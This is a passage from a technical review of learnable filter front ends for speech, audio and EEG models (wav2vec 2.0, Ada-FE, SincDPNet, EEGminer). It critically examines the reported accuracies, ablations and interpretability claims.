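In an earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023) tested whether people can still interpret the filters in almost the same front end. They trained it on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and plotted each filter's frequency response, sorted by peak frequency. The plot resembled a gammatone filterbank, with wider bands at higher frequencies. The taps started from random values, so this layout can't be left over from the initialisation, as it can in LEAF. That makes it better evidence than LEAF's layout that ear-like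 spacing suits speech recognition.

The individual filters blocked frequencies outside their bands less well than gammatone filters do, and several had no clear passband. To test whether the recogniser needed these poorly tuned filters, Vieting and colleagues ranked all 150 filters by how sharply peaked their responses were and silenced some of them during recognition. Silencing the 20 least sharp filters changed the word error rate by less than 0.1 points. Silencing the 50 least sharp raised it from 7.0% to 7.7%, while silencing just the five sharpest clearly reduced accuracy.

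So removing the filters that are hardest to describe hurt the model's performance least. This is stronger evidence of which filters the model uses than SincNet's cumulative response. But free filters require both the plots and the ablation to get a description that SincNet's cutoffs largely provide from the start.

Some free front ends are harder to interpret. The same study examined the front end of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, whose first layer has 512 filters of ten taps each. At 16,000 samples per second, ten taps cover 0.6 milliseconds, too short to separate tones much less than 1,600 Hz apart. The filters therefore had wide passbands, and about a quarter of them peaked at 0 or 8,000 Hz. Any finer separation of frequencies has to happen in later layers, after nonlinear steps.

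### A two-dimensional variant

Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) removed more of the traditional structure in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*. They kept a first layer of randomly initialised free filters but replaced the temporal integration with six two-dimensional convolutional layers, which treat the filter outputs as an image. Each convolution step combines a patch of three neighbouring moments by three neighbouring channels.

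The table compares this design with others on LibriSpeech's clean and harder test recordings. The parameter counts cover everything before the main network.

| Front end | Parameters | Word error, clean (%) | Word error, harder (%) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 1.4 million | 2.7 | 5.6 | – |
| Free filters with temporal integration | 12.4 million | 3.0 | 6.0 | 106% |
| wav2vec 2.0 design | 5.0 million | 2.9 | 6.3 | 25% |
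| Two-dimensional, 128 filters | 2.3 million | 2.9 | 5.9 | 57% |
| Two-dimensional, 8 filters | 0.3 million | 2.9 | 6.2 | 6% |

Log-mel features were again the most accurate, even with three times as much training speech as in Switchboard. Vieting and colleagues suggest this is partly because they used only mild speed changes in training, not the stronger tempo changes that had helped before. Learning the filters also made little difference. With 80 filters, a frozen gammatone filterbank had error rates of 3.0% and 5.9%, and learned filters that started from random taps had 2.9% and 5.9%.

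The learned filters again resembled a gammatone filterbank, but this time they also formed groups in which the frequency rose or fell steadily from one channel to the next, which made the first layer easier to interpret. This ordering probably arose because the next layer combines only three neighbouring channels at a time, so it works better when related frequencies are side by side.

### Filters that change with the input

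LEAF's parameters stay fixed after training. Zhang and colleagues compared LEAF with Ada-FE, a front end that keeps adjusting its filters as sound comes in. Ada-FE imitates the inner ear, which changes its sensitivity in response to sound.

Ada-FE cuts the sound into frames of 11 milliseconds. A fixed bank of 40 Gabor filters splits each frame into bands, and subtracting neighbouring bands from each other sharpens their edges and leaves 39. A second bank of 39 Gabor filters then filters these again. Its centre frequencies are fixed, but its bandwidths depend on the previous frame through the Q factor (centre frequency divided by bandwidth):

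Q(t) = Q_E(t−1) + Q_FM(t−1)

Q_E comes from a hand-written rule that gives a low Q when a band is loud and a high Q when it is quiet. Q_FM comes from a small neural network, the controller, which measures how the frequency within each band fluctuated in the previous frame. Training adjusts the controller together with the back end to reduce classification errors, so nobody has to supply correct Q values.

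For a filter centred on 3,000 Hz, a Q of 1.5 gives a band 2,000 Hz wide. Raising Q to 2.5 narrows the band to 1,200 Hz and makes the filter amplify its centre frequency about 1.7 times as much. The table gives accuracies in percent, with EfficientNet-B0 as the back end.

| Task | LEAF | Ada-FE without adaptation | Ada-FE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 51.2 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| Music genre | 47.9 | 45.5 | 54.8 |
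| Emotion in speech | 51.1 | 48.6 | 58.0 |
| Spoken commands | 89.9 | 87.2 | 90.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from learning fixed filters. However, the version without adaptation learns nothing in its front end, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning Q from the benefit of changing it in every frame.

Meng and colleagues made the missing comparison in their 2025 work on PCEN. They kept LEAF's filters fixed, reduced PCEN to two exponents per band, and compared exponents set once during training with exponents that a controller reset in every frame. They tested on clean recordings and on a mix of clean recordings and recordings with background voices, music or sudden changes in loudness.

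| Task | Clean: fixed | Clean: learned | Clean: adaptive | Mixed: fixed | Mixed: learned | Mixed: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 55.8 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 55.8 |
| Music genre | 47.9 | 50.6 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| Emotion in speech | 50.9 | 52.0 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 52.0 |
| Speaker | 41.3 | 35.4 | 49.8 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 49.4 |

The adaptive version beat the learned one everywhere except on clean music, often by a wide margin. Some of the improvement may come from the controller's memory rather than from better normalisation. The controller is a recurrent network, which the other versions lack. It carries information from one frame to the next and could pass some of it to the classifier through the exponents.

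### Reading a moving filter

A table of cutoffs can describe SincNet's filters. A table can also list Ada-FE's centre frequencies, but its bandwidths depend on the recording, and there are about 3,500 of them for every second of sound. The version by Meng and colleagues is easier to describe because its bands stay fixed and only their normalisation changes.

We can still plot how Q changes during a recording. Zhang and colleagues did this for three filters over one second of speech and found that Q generally fell when the energy in the band rose. But the hand-written rule is designed to produce this pattern, so the plot shows little about what the controller learned. A simplified Ada-FE without the rule was about as accurate, and plots of its Q values would be more informative.

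*BiEAR* (Meng, Ambikairajah and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to locate speakers from two-ear recordings, with a separate controller for each ear. With three speakers talking at once, the average error in direction was 10.5 degrees without a controller, 10.2 with one shared controller and 8.0 with two. The shared controller accounts for most of the added parameters but reduced the error by only 0.3 degrees, so the network's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

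They also examined the filters for a speaker to the front right. The right ear's filters became narrower at middle and high frequencies, where the head blocks sound and creates a useful loudness difference between the ears, and wider at low frequencies, where timing differences are more useful. This makes acoustic sense, but it is only one example, and the researchers interpreted it after seeing the result. A stronger test would be to predict the pattern for many directions in advance, then hold Q constant and check whether errors increase where expected.

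The range of possible Q values also makes "bandpass" a less accurate description of these filters. Meng and colleagues allow Q to fall to 0.05, which gives a filter centred on 821 Hz a nominal bandwidth of more than 16,000 Hz, so it passes almost everything in the recording. Even with a complete record of Q, explaining why the filters changed requires interpreting the controller, which is an ordinary neural network.

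### A free filter beside a Gabor filter

Wei, Gong and Lv (2026), in *Lightweight ML-Based Automatic Sleep Staging Framework with Constrained CNN and Mamba*, combined parametric and free filters in a model that identifies sleep stages from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltage on the scalp. They started with Gabor filters with learned position, width, frequency and phase. Because these only partly matched EEG waveforms, they added a free filter, summed its output with the Gabor outputs and passed the result through another convolutional layer.

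With a simple classifier, adding the free filter to the Gabor filters raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.7%. The score for REM sleep rose from 64% to 78%, but the score for N1, the lightest stage of sleep, fell from 42% to 28%. The full model, with a more powerful classifier, reached 87.9% overall and 54% on N1. These figures are uncertain because adding five more people to the 40 in the dataset cut the full model's accuracy to 74.4%. Training that unstable could also produce the five-point gain seen with the free filter.

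The sum makes the Gabor parameters much less informative. If g is a Gabor filter, w the free filter, x the signal and ∗ convolution, then

g ∗ x + w ∗ x = (g + w) ∗ x

The two filters therefore act as a single filter whose taps are the sums of their taps, and that filter can have any shape. If the Gabor filter is centred on 13 Hz, the free filter could add a second band at 2 Hz or cancel the band at 13 Hz, and the Gabor parameters would look the same. Researchers have to plot the frequency response of the combined taps to see what the front end passes, as with any free filter. Keeping the two outputs in separate channels would preserve the meaning of the Gabor parameters and let researchers switch off either branch to measure what it contributes.

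### What current large speech models use

Most recent large models with published descriptions use neither parametric nor free filters on the waveform. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* kept log-mel input despite having 20 million hours of training audio, so a shortage of data can't explain the choice. *FireRedAudio* (2026) also uses log-mel features. Its encoder starts from Whisper's trained weights, so it needs the kind of input Whisper was trained on. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes the speech encoder but still uses log-mel input, training a language model to interpret the 80 bands directly.

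Free filters remain in some encoders that learn from unlabelled audio. *JASPER* (2026), for example, applies convolutional layers directly to the waveform.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both designed and free filters within one family of models. The two smallest models, E2B and E4B, use mel filterbanks and an audio encoder. In place of both, the 12B model uses a single learned projection, which converts each 40-millisecond chunk of the waveform (640 samples) into the language model's input. Each number in that input is a weighted sum of the chunk's 640 samples, so the projection is in effect a bank of free 640-tap filters, each computed once per chunk.

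The 12B model translates speech into English about as well as E4B, scoring 41.9 against 42.0 for German and 50.5 against 49.4 for Russian on a standard measure. But its language model is almost three times as large, which may hide a loss in quality from dropping the mel features. The approach also depends on training the language model with audio. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes feeding short frames of raw audio to a frozen language model. The word error rate stayed near 94%, and the developers went back to log-mel features and a Whisper encoder.

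*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) tests how well properties of speech, such as pitch, can be predicted from each layer of the 12B Gemma model. Each prediction comes from a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. Immediately after the projection, the probe predicted pitch no better than guessing the average. By the fourth layer, it explained 93% of the variation in pitch.

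Some delay like this is unavoidable. Shifting a tone by half a cycle reverses the sign of every weighted sum of its samples but leaves the pitch unchanged, so a linear probe on a linear projection can't recover the pitch. The model first needs a nonlinear step, such as the squaring that LEAF does right after its filters. Plotting the frequency responses of Gemma's projection would not show where the model computes the pitch. The probes locate that information more precisely, but as Rahul and colleagues point out, they don't establish that the model uses it. The identity of speech sounds became easiest to recover later still, at layer 11 of 48.

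## SincDPNet: can the filters explain the errors?

A network's errors are easier to trace back to its first layer when little comes after that layer. *SincDPNet* (Chowdhury, Samui and Saha, 2026) describes a classifier for bathroom sounds whose smallest version has 2,848 parameters. The researchers designed it to monitor older people who live alone, in a room where a camera would be unacceptable. Its first layer is a set of sinc filters, and they tried to connect the classifier's mistakes to the acoustics of the sounds.

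### Seven sounds in five bathrooms

The recordings come from five bathrooms in India: two in homes, two in hostels and one in an institute. The seven classes are flush, shower, bathroom tap, basin tap, door, walker or crutch, and "unknown" for everything else. Each class has about 55 minutes of sound, recorded at 20,000 samples per second.

Chowdhury and colleagues cut the recordings into 21,387 clips of 1.5 seconds. They report that neighbouring clips overlap by about two-thirds, but 385 minutes of sound would then give about 45,000 clips, so the real overlap is probably closer to one-third.

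If the researchers had divided the clips at random, some test clips would have contained some of the same audio as training clips. Even clips that don't overlap have the same echo, plumbing and microphone position if they come from the same room. A network could then score well by recognising a particular tap in a particular room, which wouldn't help it in other bathrooms.

To avoid this, Chowdhury and colleagues trained on three rooms, used a fourth to choose between designs and tested on the fifth. Accuracy in the unseen room ranged from 69% to 80%, whereas splitting the same recordings at random gave nearly perfect scores.

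The weakness of this split is its single test room, a hostel bathroom on the same campus as two of the three training rooms. The paper also describes a test that holds out each of the five rooms in turn, but gives no results from it.

### A sinc layer and a small back end

The smallest version, the compact model, has 25 sinc filters, each with two learned numbers, as in SincNet. Each filter is 401 taps long, or 20 milliseconds. The network takes the absolute value of each filter's output, normalises it and keeps the largest of every few neighbouring values. This gives a grid of 25 bands by time, which the back end processes like an image.

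The back end uses depthwise-separable convolutions to save parameters. An ordinary convolutional layer that turns 24 channels into 48 with 3 × 3 kernels needs 9 × 24 × 48 = 10,368 weights. A separable layer first applies one kernel to each channel, which takes 9 × 24 = 216 weights, and then mixes the channels at each point, which takes another 24 × 48 = 1,152. The total is 1,368, about an eighth as many.

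The compact model has four of these layers. It then averages each channel over the whole clip and scores each class with a weighted sum of the averages.

### Learned, frozen and free filters

Chowdhury and colleagues measured what the sinc layer contributes by changing the front end and keeping the same back end. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of macro-F1, the average F1 score across the seven classes, over three training runs.

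| Front end | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Learned sinc filters | 0.651 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen sinc filters | 0.644 ± 0.046 |
| MFCC features | 0.636 ± 0.044 |
| Free filters | 0.615 ± 0.051 |

The data don't establish the order of the front ends, though it is the order a supporter of designed front ends would hope for. With three runs per front end and a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages is uncertain by about 0.04, which is larger than any difference in the table. Confirming the largest, 0.036, would take roughly 30 runs per front end, and confirming the 0.007 between learned and frozen filters would take about 800. Comparing runs in pairs might require fewer if the same random seed tends to help or hurt every front end alike, but the paper gives only the averages.

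Other results from the same experiments show that a difference of 0.007 means little. The model with learned 401-tap filters appears twice, with scores of 0.651 and 0.657. Changing the number of filters from 25 to 32 lowered the score to 0.628, while 64 filters raised it to 0.663. There is no obvious reason for 32 filters to do worse than both 25 and 64, so the drop is probably noise.

In the paper's discussion, learning the cutoffs accounts for a gain of 0.027 and the bandpass shape for 0.014, but the table lists these gains as 0.007 and 0.029. The discussion also lists 128 filter parameters, which would be right for 64 filters but not for 25, so parts of the discussion may describe an earlier version of the model.

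The frozen filters seem to have done about as well as the learned ones, which agrees with most of the earlier experiments on filters that stay near their starting values. Some developers freeze the filters on purpose. In *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) built a detector of synthetic speech with examples of only six kinds of attack for training and development. They found that learning the cutoffs led to overfitting, so they fixed them and tried three layouts instead.

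The best of the three filter layouts depended on the test. Over all the attacks, it was the one with its narrowest bands at high frequencies, the reverse of the mel scale. On the attack that had been hardest to detect, spacing the bands evenly in hertz roughly halved the penalty for errors compared with a conventional detector, although the conventional detector was better overall.

Chowdhury and colleagues plotted SincDPNet's learned filters and found many at low and middle frequencies and few at high ones. They connect this to the frequencies where running water has most of its energy. But a mel filterbank has a similar layout before training, and they don't show how far the filters moved during training.

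### Larger models and another room

The researchers also searched for better designs by training 24 versions with different numbers of filters and different back ends. The table compares three of these with other networks in the test room.

| Model | Input | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SincDPNet, 59 filters | waveform | 14,040 | 80.2 | 0.760 ± 0.019 |
| SincNet | waveform | 132,327 | 76.7 | 0.712 ± 0.013 |
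| DS-CNN | MFCC | 18,311 | 75.3 | 0.705 ± 0.063 |
| SincDPNet, 78 filters | waveform | 3,408 | 75.6 | 0.673 ± 0.029 |
| SincDPNet, 25 filters | waveform | 2,848 | 75.7 | 0.661 ± 0.049 |
| DPNet | waveform | 4,944 | 69.3 | 0.612 ± 0.009 |

The version with 59 filters beat SincNet by more than the variation between runs can easily explain, and it used about a tenth of the parameters, which is a good result for a device with little memory. The comparison with DPNet, an earlier model with free filters and a similar back end, is less clear. The compact SincDPNet scored 0.049 higher, but its runs varied by that much.

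These figures don't include variation between rooms, which may be larger. In the room used to choose the design, the version with 59 filters scored 0.894 and the compact version 0.802. Both scored more than 0.13 lower in the test room. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers picked designs that happened to do well in the first room. But the drop is several times the gap between SincDPNet and SincNet, so the ranking could easily change in a sixth bathroom.

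### Do similar sounds predict the errors?

Before training, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how similar the classes were, using standard descriptions of a sound's spectrum. One of these is the centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy. They treated each feature as a bell curve for each class and calculated how much the curves for two classes overlap. This measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

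BC(i, j) = exp(−¼·ln[¼·(σᵢ²/σⱼ² + σⱼ²/σᵢ² + 2)] − ¼·(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature within a class. The coefficient is 1 if the two curves are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. If the curves are equally wide and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the first term is zero and the coefficient is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The researchers averaged the coefficients over several features to get one number for each pair of classes.

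They also gave each class a difficulty score, which combines its average overlap with the other classes, internal variety, share of the data, amount of silence and variation in loudness. The table compares this score with recall, the percentage of a class's test clips that the compact model recognised.

| Sound | Difficulty score | Mean overlap | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush | 0.74 | 0.50 | 61.6 |
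| Door | 0.54 | 0.42 | 24.9 |
| Basin tap | 0.45 | 0.46 | 8.2 |
| Shower | 0.43 | 0.47 | 89.4 |
| Walker or crutch | 0.31 | 0.38 | 97.6 |
| Bathroom tap | 0.25 | 0.42 | 77.0 |
| Unknown | 0.22 | 0.31 | 88.0 |

Chowdhury and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.07 between the difficulty score and error rate. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, so −0.07 means the score did not predict which classes the model got wrong. They acknowledge this and add that changing the weights in the score did not produce a stable positive correlation.

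However, the numbers in the table give a correlation of +0.57, so the two figures can't both be right. The three classes with the highest difficulty scores are also the three with the lowest recall. With only seven classes, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so neither figure is much evidence of whether the score works.

The recalls have a second inconsistency. They average 63.8%, but in the paper's benchmark the same model has an average recall of 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three runs. With that average and spread, none of the three runs can have a recall below about 71%, so the 63.8% must come from some other run or model, unless one of the figures is wrong.

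Across pairs of classes, the reported correlation between overlap and confusion is 0.39. This is modest, since the pairs' ranks on one measure account for about 15% of the variation in their ranks on the other. Seven classes make 21 pairs, and even if these were independent, the correlation would fall just short of statistical significance. They aren't independent, because each class appears in six of them. One could allow for this by shuffling the class names in the overlap data in all 5,040 possible ways and counting how often the correlation is at least 0.39.

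The correlation tests whether similar sounds are harder to tell apart, which would be true of most classifiers, so even a strong correlation would not show that the filters explain the errors. The researchers calculated the overlap from the recordings alone, without using the learned cutoffs, and could have made the same comparison for a network with MFCC features or free filters. SincNet, with a different back end, also confused water sounds with one another and doors with walkers.

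Another analysis does use the filters, plotting how strongly each one responds to each class. Flushes, showers and bathroom taps activate nearly the same filters, which is consistent with the model's confusion among them. Basin taps had the lowest recall of any class, at 8.2%, even though they activate a distinct group of filters and so look easy to recognise from the plot. The compact model labelled 55.7% of them as bathroom taps and 23.0% as showers.

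The back end probably causes the errors on basin taps. The version with 59 filters and a much larger back end recognised 85.2% of basin taps. The version with 78 filters and a small back end still did badly on them, so extra filters alone did not solve the problem. The front end seems to pass on enough information about these taps, but the compact model fails to use it.

This evidence probably comes from only 61 basin-tap clips recorded in the test room, or about a minute of running water. All five percentages that the paper gives for basin taps, across three models, match whole numbers out of 61 (for example, 5 out of 61 is 8.2%). Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so these clips determine a seventh of each model's score, which may be one reason the scores vary so much between runs.

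### Doors taken for walkers

The compact model labelled 67.7% of door clips as a walker or crutch, but only 1.0% of walker and crutch clips as a door. Chowdhury and colleagues sorted 1,209 errors by type and found 774 confusions between these short, sharp sounds. They found 406 among the water sounds, which they had expected to cause more errors.

Similar average spectra could explain why the model confuses doors and walkers, but not why the errors go in only one direction, because spectral overlap is symmetric.

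An example shows how the same overlap can lead to very different errors. Suppose the back end reduces each clip to one number, with an average of 0 for walkers and 2 for doors and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The overlap is 0.61, as before. If the model calls everything above 1 a door, it gets 16% of each class wrong. With the same sounds and filters but a threshold of 2.33, it mistakes 1% of walkers for doors and 63% of doors for walkers, which is close to what SincDPNet did.

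The researchers suggest a different explanation, based on timing. A walker or crutch usually makes a series of impacts, and a single impact can sound like a door. But this would lead the model to mistake walkers for doors, which it almost never did. Timing better explains the opposite error, mistaking doors for walkers. A 1.5-second clip may contain only one crutch impact, so the network could learn that a single knock means a walker. The door class also includes knocking, which is itself a series of impacts.

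The back end is poorly suited to using the rhythm in any case. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, each feature the compact model computes before its final averaging depends on at most about 40 milliseconds of sound, much less than the time between two steps with a crutch. The model can detect how much of a clip consists of impacts, but it can't directly measure the time between them. Chowdhury and colleagues also blame the back end, since its pooling discards fine timing, and they propose a longer time context or a second classifier for these two classes.

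Rhythm can't fully explain the errors, though, because the version with 59 filters recognised 69.0% of doors even though each of its features still covers less than 60 milliseconds. The choice of rooms may also matter. A door is part of its room, so the test room's door was new to the network, but the researchers may have carried the same walker or crutch from room to room. Holding out each room in turn would help to test this. Moving the threshold between the two classes would also help. If a different threshold greatly reduced the door errors without adding many walker errors, the back end would already have most of the information needed to separate the classes.

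Someone relying on the system should not trust it when it reports a walker, because the sound may have been a door. That advice comes from counting the errors, which is possible with any classifier, however opaque its first layer.

### Fifty readable parameters

The compact model's 25 filters have 50 learned numbers, or 1.8% of its 2,848 parameters. A person can read all 50 in hertz and know which frequencies reach the rest of the network. The other 2,798 parameters determine what the network does with those frequencies, including how it distinguishes a door from a walker. Unlike a cutoff frequency, these parameters don't have individual meanings.

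The 25 filters hold a small share of the parameters but can still have a large influence, because all the sound passes through them. They also account for most of the computation. If the layer computes an output for every sample, it needs about 300 million multiplications per clip, roughly nine-tenths of the total or more.

This makes the readable layer slow to run. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small, cheap computer, the compact model took 436 milliseconds per clip, compared with 15 for DPNet, which has more parameters. The version with 78 filters took 886 milliseconds, although it has only 560 more parameters than the compact one. All three models still process a clip in less than the 1.5 seconds it takes to record.

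The share also doesn't measure how much the model gains from learning those 50 numbers. With the filters frozen at their initial values, the score fell by only 0.007.

Other small models have an even lower share of readable parameters. *Tartar* (Bezaitis, Själander and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword spotter for low-power chips that also combines sinc filters with separable convolutions. Its seven filters have 14 learned cutoffs, which is about one in 4,000 of the model's roughly 57,500 parameters.

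To save computation, Bezaitis and colleagues use filters of only 51 taps at 16,000 samples per second, because longer ones did not improve accuracy. Filters this short cut off very gradually, so the 14 cutoffs only roughly describe the frequency bands they let through. After training, they also round the taps to 8-bit integers and store them as an ordinary convolutional layer, so finding out which frequencies the chip lets through requires computing the frequency response from the rounded taps.

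## EEGminer: a brain-signal model readable from input to output

About 98% of SincDPNet's parameters are in an opaque back end. *EEGminer* (Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues, 2021), a model designed for EEG recordings, replaces this kind of back end with standard measurements and a weighted sum. Its smallest version has 113 learned parameters, and a neuroscientist could state the meaning of nearly every one in a sentence.

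### Rhythms and electrodes

An EEG records the voltage at several electrodes on the scalp, typically a few hundred times per second. The signal is a mixture of rhythms, which researchers divide into named bands: delta (1 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz). The letter in an electrode's name gives its region, with O for the back of the head, P for the area in front of it, T for the sides and F for the front. Odd numbers are on the left and even numbers on the right, so O2 is at the back on the right.

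The boundaries between the standard EEG frequency bands are conventions, and a useful rhythm may cross one of them. EEGminer therefore learns its own bands, separately for each electrode in most versions.

### Generalised Gaussian filters

Each filter has three learned numbers: a centre frequency μ, a width h and a shape β. Its response at frequency f is

F(f) = exp(−ln 2 · (|f − μ| / (h/2))^β)

At a distance of h/2 from the centre, the fraction equals one and the response is one half for any β, so h is always the width at half strength. With β = 2, the response is a bell curve, as in a Gabor filter. As β grows, the response approaches one inside the band and zero outside it, and in the limit it becomes SincNet's ideal rectangle. The table shows the response of a filter centred on 10 Hz and 4 Hz wide.

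| Frequency | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 Hz | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 12 Hz | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13 Hz | 0.21 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| 14 Hz | 0.06 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

A filter with a perfectly rectangular frequency response would be almost impossible to train, because a small shift in a cutoff changes the response only at the edge. SincNet's filters can be trained because their finite length blurs the edges, but they still get most of their gradient from frequencies near a cutoff. At 128 samples per second, the rate of EEGminer's main dataset, the edges of a 129-tap sinc filter are only about 3.3 Hz wide. Ludwig and colleagues expected this to be a bigger problem for EEG than for speech because EEG is much noisier.

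EEGminer starts every filter with a centre of 23 Hz, a width of 44 Hz and a β of 2, so each one passes everything from 1 to 45 Hz at half strength or more. Lowering the centre from 23 to 22 Hz raises the response at 10 Hz from 0.79 to 0.81. If that reduces the error, training keeps lowering the centre and can also narrow the filter.

Starting with wide filters matters as much as giving them a smooth shape. Once a filter narrows, it has the same vanishing-gradient problem that Yamamoto and Okusa described for LEAF's Gabor filters, so training has to find the right frequency region while the filter is still wide.

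EEGminer filters a recording by computing its spectrum and multiplying it by F. This needs no taps or window, so the learned width is the filter's actual width. The stored shape parameter, however, is easy to misread. To speed up training, the researchers store a number between 2 and 3 and convert it to a shape β between 2 and 10, so a stored value of 2.5 means a β of 6.

### Three fixed measurements

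The filtered signals go into a feature stage with no learned parameters. Ludwig and colleagues built three versions of it.

The first measures magnitude, the average strength of the filtered signal, which shows how much of a band is present at an electrode. The second measures the correlation between the filtered signals of two electrodes. It ignores the sign, so values run from 0 for unrelated signals to 1 for signals that move exactly together or exactly opposite to each other.

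The third is the phase-locking value, which depends only on timing:

PLV = |(1/T) · Σ e^(iΔφ(t))|

Here T is the number of samples and Δφ(t) is how far one signal is ahead of the other in its cycle at time t. Each term is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction Δφ. If one signal is always a quarter of a cycle ahead, all the arrows point the same way and the value is 1. If the lead drifts evenly through the whole cycle, the arrows cancel and the value is 0. The measure compares signals in the same band, so all electrodes use the same filters in this version.

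The researchers gave each electrode two filters. For the 14-electrode headset in their main experiment, the magnitude version has 113 parameters: 84 for the filters (14 × 2 × 3), 28 weights and one constant.

### Reading one weight

The last stage standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

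p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w·z))

In this formula, z is a standardised feature, w its weight and b the constant. When Ludwig and colleagues trained the model to tell music listening from rest, one filter at O2, at the back right of the head, settled on the alpha band, with a weight that made more alpha there count as evidence of music. Suppose that weight is 0.5, b is zero and every other feature is average. The output is then 0.50 when alpha at O2 is average, 0.62 when it is one standard deviation above average and 0.38 when it is one below.

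Interpreting the weights this way depends on the standardisation. A wide filter lets through more signal than a narrow one, so without standardisation a weight would partly reflect the filter's width. Differences in gain caused a similar distortion in the plots of SincNet's filters. The weights also show whether the rest of the model uses a band at all, which SincNet's cutoffs do not.

To keep the list of features short, the researchers add a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant γ times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. In the music model, the penalty largely removed three electrodes. The researchers tuned γ by hand, using values from 0.002 to 0.03, mostly to get the number of features they wanted, so the length of the list is partly their choice. A zero weight doesn't prove that an electrode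 has no relevant activity, because when two electrodes carry the same information, this kind of penalty often keeps only one of them.

### Music, sex and emotion

The main dataset comes from an experiment with the Science Museum in London. The researchers recorded EEG from 761 visitors aged 12 and over, first for 30 seconds at rest and then during 30-second excerpts of 30 popular songs. One task was to tell rest from music, using one random song per person. Another was to tell female from male participants using EEG recorded while they listened.

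The third task used SEED, a public dataset in which 15 people watched emotional film clips while wearing 62 electrodes. The model had to classify the clips as positive or negative.

In every task, the researchers divided the participants into ten groups and tested on each group after training on the other nine, so no model was tested on people whose data it was trained on. The score is the share of recordings classified correctly, averaged over the two classes, and guessing gives 0.50. The brackets in the table show the number of parameters, or the number of input features for the linear classifiers, which use the conventional bands. ShallowConvNet and EEGNet are standard convolutional networks for EEG with unconstrained filters.

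| Model | Music or rest | Female or male | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGminer, magnitude | 0.70 (113) | 0.69 (113) | 0.75 (497) |
| EEGminer, correlation | 0.68 (267) | 0.74 (267) | 0.74 (4,155) |
| EEGminer, phase locking | 0.66 (189) | 0.72 (189) | 0.75 (3,789) |
| Linear, fixed bands, magnitude | 0.68 (84) | 0.70 (84) | 0.75 (434) |
| Linear, fixed bands, correlation | 0.67 (3,486) | 0.76 (3,486) | 0.73 (69,006) |
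| ShallowConvNet | 0.71 (42,001) | 0.74 (42,001) | 0.71 (112,401) |
| EEGNet | 0.67 (1,573) | 0.77 (3,273) | 0.67 (1,637) |

On the music task, EEGminer, with 113 parameters, scores about the same as a network with 42,001, given that both scores vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between groups. On the sex task, its best version scores 0.03 lower than EEGNet. It scores highest on the emotion task, but those results are too uncertain to rank the models, because the scores vary by 0.09 to 0.15 and, with 15 participants, each test group contains only one or two people.

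The linear classifiers with fixed bands did about as well as EEGminer on all three tasks, so learning the bands hardly improved accuracy. Similarly, learned filters barely beat a mel filterbank with similar compression. Learning the bands did shorten the description, from 84 features to 28 in the magnitude version and from 3,486 to 182 in the correlation version.

The journal version, by Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2024), has 721 participants instead of 761 and adds a dataset on mental workload. It also reports accuracy similar to that of opaque networks.

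### What the filters found

Unlike LEAF's filters, EEGminer's moved far from where they started. Many narrowed from 44 Hz wide to a single conventional band, such as alpha at O2, theta at P7 and high beta at AF3, near the front of the head. All the filters started in the same place, so the differences between electrodes can't be left over from the initialisation. The training procedure may have helped the filters move. The researchers gave them more momentum than the classifier, so each update carried over more of the previous ones, and found that this improved performance.

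The music model associated listening with less low-frequency activity and more high beta and gamma activity at the front of the head, and with more alpha activity at the back. These features were similar across the ten training runs, but this is weaker evidence than ten independent runs would provide, because any two runs shared eight-ninths of their training participants and all ten started from the same filters.

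The features may also reflect something other than music. The rest recording always came first, so the model could have learned to detect how long a person had been sitting. Alpha at the back of the head often rises as people become less alert. Frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements and facial muscle activity, although the researchers asked participants to keep still and cleaned the recordings. A readable model makes the elapsed-time explanation easy to notice, but only a rest period between or after the songs would separate the effect of time from that of music.

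For the correlation version, the main finding was stronger coupling between high frequencies at T7, on the left, and low frequencies at F8, at the front right. Ludwig and colleagues connect this and similar features to the different roles of the left and right temporal lobes in hearing music. But the correlation between two filtered signals depends only on frequencies that both contain. If we multiply a 10 Hz wave by a 30 Hz wave and average over one second, the positive and negative products cancel exactly, however closely the two brain areas interact. The feature must come from frequencies where the two filters overlap, so it is misleading to describe it as a link between high and low frequencies.

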